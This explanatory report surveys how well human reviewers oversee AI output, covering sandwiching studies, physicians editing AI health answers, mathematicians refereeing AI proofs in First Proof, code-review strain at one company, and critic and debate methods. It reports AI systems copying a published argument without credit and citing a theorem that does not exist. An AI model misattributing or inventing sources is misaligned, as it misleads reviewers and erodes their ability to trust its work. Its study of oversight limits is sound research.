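The participants with the AI beat the AI alone by about ten points, although they knew less than the experts. They looked for signs of error they could recognise without knowing the answer. Some asked the AI for a quotation, then searched the story for it. Others asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation to see whether the AI contradicted itself. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long arguments.

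However, the participants were overconfident. When the group's vote was 99% confident, the highest the scale allowed, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the reading questions. Unlike real overseers, the participants also saw the correct answer after every question. No experts took part, because the study used answer keys in their place.

Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant in each group from the averages because sandwiching requires people who lack some of the necessary skills. Without the AI, these two people scored 84% and 89%, higher than the other participants averaged with it. Excluding them is reasonable for testing a method of supervision, but the results don't show whether the assistant would have helped the best participants. The chatbot is also very old by now, and a newer AI may contradict itself less often when it is wrong.

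### Physicians rewriting AI answers

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test built on 5,000 conversations about health, included an experiment with typical experts. Physicians wrote the best reply they could to a user's question, and some of them were given AI answers to use and improve. Those physicians improved on the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models but couldn't improve on those of its April 2025 models.

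This comes closer to testing oversight than a contest between physicians and AI would, because the physicians saw the AI's answers and decided what to change. A higher score means that their changes improved the answers on balance.

HealthBench scores don't show how many errors physicians found when they edited the AI's answers, because corrections and new mistakes can cancel out. The benchmark scores a reply against a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation, such as whether it recommends emergency care. A physician who removes one dangerous sentence along with a page of sound but unnecessary advice may lower the score and still make the reply safer. To measure what share of errors physicians catch, researchers would have to mark the errors in the AI's answers beforehand and count how many remained after editing.

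### Thirty mathematicians and two days

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions are known but unpublished. For its third batch, First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours to work on ten problems. Thirty specialists then met for two days in October to grade the anonymised solutions. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a solution passed if its average score for correctness was at least 0.5, on a scale where a wrong proof could score below zero and a blank page scored zero. ProofCouncil, which calls GPT-6 Astra and other models many times, produced passing solutions to nine problems. Astra alone did so for seven, and the other three systems for four, three and none.

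The negative scores were meant to discourage systems from submitting wrong proofs, which take up referees' time. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five of the ten problems. Three of its five attempts passed, so referees read two failed proofs from Siege, compared with three from Astra, which attempted all ten.

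The project's second batch, in June, shows in more detail what such referees can detect. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 solutions from four systems, with each solution graded by two or three specialists. One proof depended on a false lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. Another relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, which it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees noticed that the earlier paper contains no such theorem.

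The AI systems often wrote out the routine steps meticulously but passed quickly over the hardest ones. This makes spot checks unreliable. If one step in 40 is wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it. A specialist who knows which steps are hardest can check those first.

These referees had an advantage that overseers of new research won't have, because each problem already had a solution. Some compared the AI's work with the author's own solution. One was evidently the mathematician whose published argument the AI systems had copied without credit. On an unsolved problem, a referee has no correct proof to compare against and may not know whether the statement is true.

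The referees also didn't have to repair anything. They asked for minor revisions if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fix the problem without a further check, and for major revisions if the approach might work but the repair would take significant effort. Their verdicts therefore measure how well specialists find errors and judge whether a repair is feasible, but not whether they can make the repair themselves.

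### How far the referees agreed

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) indicates roughly how often the second-batch referees agreed. To build a test for AI reviewers, the paper dropped one system whose proofs were full of errors, then kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 19 of about 30. Some of the disagreements were mild, such as when one referee found nothing wrong with a solution and the other wanted clearer wording. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) reports that Google had experts assess its Aletheia system's solutions to the first batch. The experts were unanimous on five of the six best solutions and split five to two on the sixth.

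Referees can agree and still miss the same error. Their separate reports can be used to estimate how many errors they missed, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one referee finds 8 errors in a set of proofs, another finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The second referee found 4 of the first one's 8, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If the second referee's 6 errors are half of the total, there are about 12:

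total errors ≈ (8 × 6) / 4 = 12

Suppose one referee finds eight errors in a proof, another finds six, and four of these are the same. Together they have found 10 errors. The overlap suggests a total of about 12 (8 × 6 / 4), so they probably missed about two. This estimate assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If both referees mostly found the obvious ones, the true total is higher. First Proof publishes its referee reports, so researchers could try this method on them.

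### What the review cost

Thirty referees working for two days is 60 days of expert time. The third batch produced at most 45 solutions, so each took at least 1.3 days of expert time to review, or about half a day for each of its two or three referees. Astra's solutions to all ten problems cost $36, or $3.60 each. If a specialist's day is worth $500, reviewing a solution costs more than 180 times as much as producing it.

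In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. At First Proof's rate, refereeing them all would take about 960 days of expert time, or 32 working days for the same thirty people. It could take much longer, because First Proof chose problems with solutions of at most 12 pages, and few mathematicians may know the fields involved.

Many of the manuscripts come with software-checked proofs, so mathematicians mainly need to check the formal statements. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A claim that people can oversee this model's mathematics is therefore much stronger for the manuscripts that have them.

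Even experts who can judge each item well may not be able to check everything. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, First Proof's organisers found some of the AI solutions to the first batch of problems nearly impossible to vet, so they recruited referees for the second.

### Code review at twice the output

Software companies have faced the same shortage of reviewers for longer. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21 to 44. The company's total more than tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each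 reviewer's load doubled.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The drop in human review seems to reflect a larger volume of pull requests rather than careless reviewers. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. Humans commented on roughly 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the later 310. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of commented reviews per person stayed about the same. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

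The reviewers thus seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra code went to automated reviewers or was approved without comment. Other evidence suggests that AI puts pressure on reviewers. In a survey described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, humans reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI's code.

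The company's code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the errors, or the AI made few, or the errors haven't surfaced yet. Nobody knew how many errors the code contained, so the study can't show which explanation is right. It also covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and let developers choose when to start using AI. The study provides much stronger evidence about how much code reviewers can handle than about how accurately they review it.

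### Critiques and debates

A reviewer who can't find an error alone may recognise it once someone points it out. OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew what there was to find. A model called CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was to reject false alarms.

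In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. The baseline is weak, since judges without a debate had little except the question to go on. The debaters could also support their arguments with quotations that software had checked against the story. A judge deciding whether a proof or a diagnosis is sound may not have evidence that reliable.

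More recent work on AI-written critiques supports the idea that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model first divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts and searches each for errors. A model then checks whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. On research-level problems, the same model had an AUC of 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging specific suspected errors, where 0.5 is guessing.

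The system's purpose is to reject wrong proofs before experts have to read them. Let *p* be the share of proofs that are valid, *r* the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects, and *m* the share of valid proofs it rejects by mistake. For every valid proof they receive, the experts have to read this many proofs in total:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − m))

Suppose one proof in ten is valid, so experts without a filter read ten proofs for each valid one. Nie and colleagues set *m* at no more than 5%. At that limit, having a model vote repeatedly on each whole proof rejected 36% of the invalid research-level proofs, which would leave experts about 7.1 proofs to read for each valid one. The two-step system rejected 58%, which would reduce that number to about 5.0. With extra training for the second step, it rejected 62%, which would reduce the number to about 4.6.

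These savings in reading time do not improve what the experts catch. The invalid proofs that reach the experts are the ones the filter missed, so experts may miss them more often too. The filter would also reject up to one in 20 valid proofs before the experts saw them. That share could be higher in practice, because researchers would have to choose the filter's cut-off for new problems from a small sample.

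Nie and colleagues also gave the system 11 OpenAI preprints, which may not be from the collection of 722. It reported mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. This suggests that a second AI can find errors that the first one's developer missed. But a mistake doesn't necessarily make a paper's main result false, so experts still have to judge how much each one matters.

### Results by type of reviewer

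| Reviewers | AI whose work they used or reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts questioning the AI | A chatbot from 2022 | About ten points more accurate than the AI alone |
| Programmers with an AI critic | ChatGPT, 2024 | Caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms |
| Physicians editing answers | OpenAI models from 2024 and April 2025 | Improved the 2024 answers but not the 2025 ones |
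| Developers reviewing colleagues' code | Coding tools from 2025 and 2026 | Commented on about as many changes each as before; accuracy unknown |
| Assembled specialists | GPT-6 Astra and other systems, October 2026 | Rejected three of Astra's ten proofs; share of errors missed unknown |

The table doesn't show that specialists are better reviewers than physicians or non-experts, because the tasks, the time allowed and the AI systems all differ. The physicians' failure to improve on the April 2025 answers is a bad sign for routine review of newer models. But a panel of specialists with a day for each answer might have improved them. To find out, researchers would have to give different kinds of reviewers the same AI answers.

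First Proof is the only one of these experiments in which people judged the output of a model as strong as Astra. There seems to be no published sandwiching experiment, repeat of the physicians' edits, or debate with human judges that uses the strongest models of 2026. The most important missing experiment is a comparison of specialists with and without an AI critic, because specialists with good AI tools are probably the strongest reviewers available.

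First Proof plans a fourth batch for January 2027 and could fill this gap by giving a random half of its referees an AI's list of suspected errors. The experiment would need a large set of proofs with known errors, and the 19 solutions on which the second-batch referees agreed contain only 24 errors. If specialists catch 60% of errors alone and 80% with an AI critic, each group needs about 80 opportunities to catch an error for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Mathematicians could reach that number by inserting errors into correct proofs, as the contractors did with ChatGPT's code, though inserted errors may be easier to find than an AI's own.
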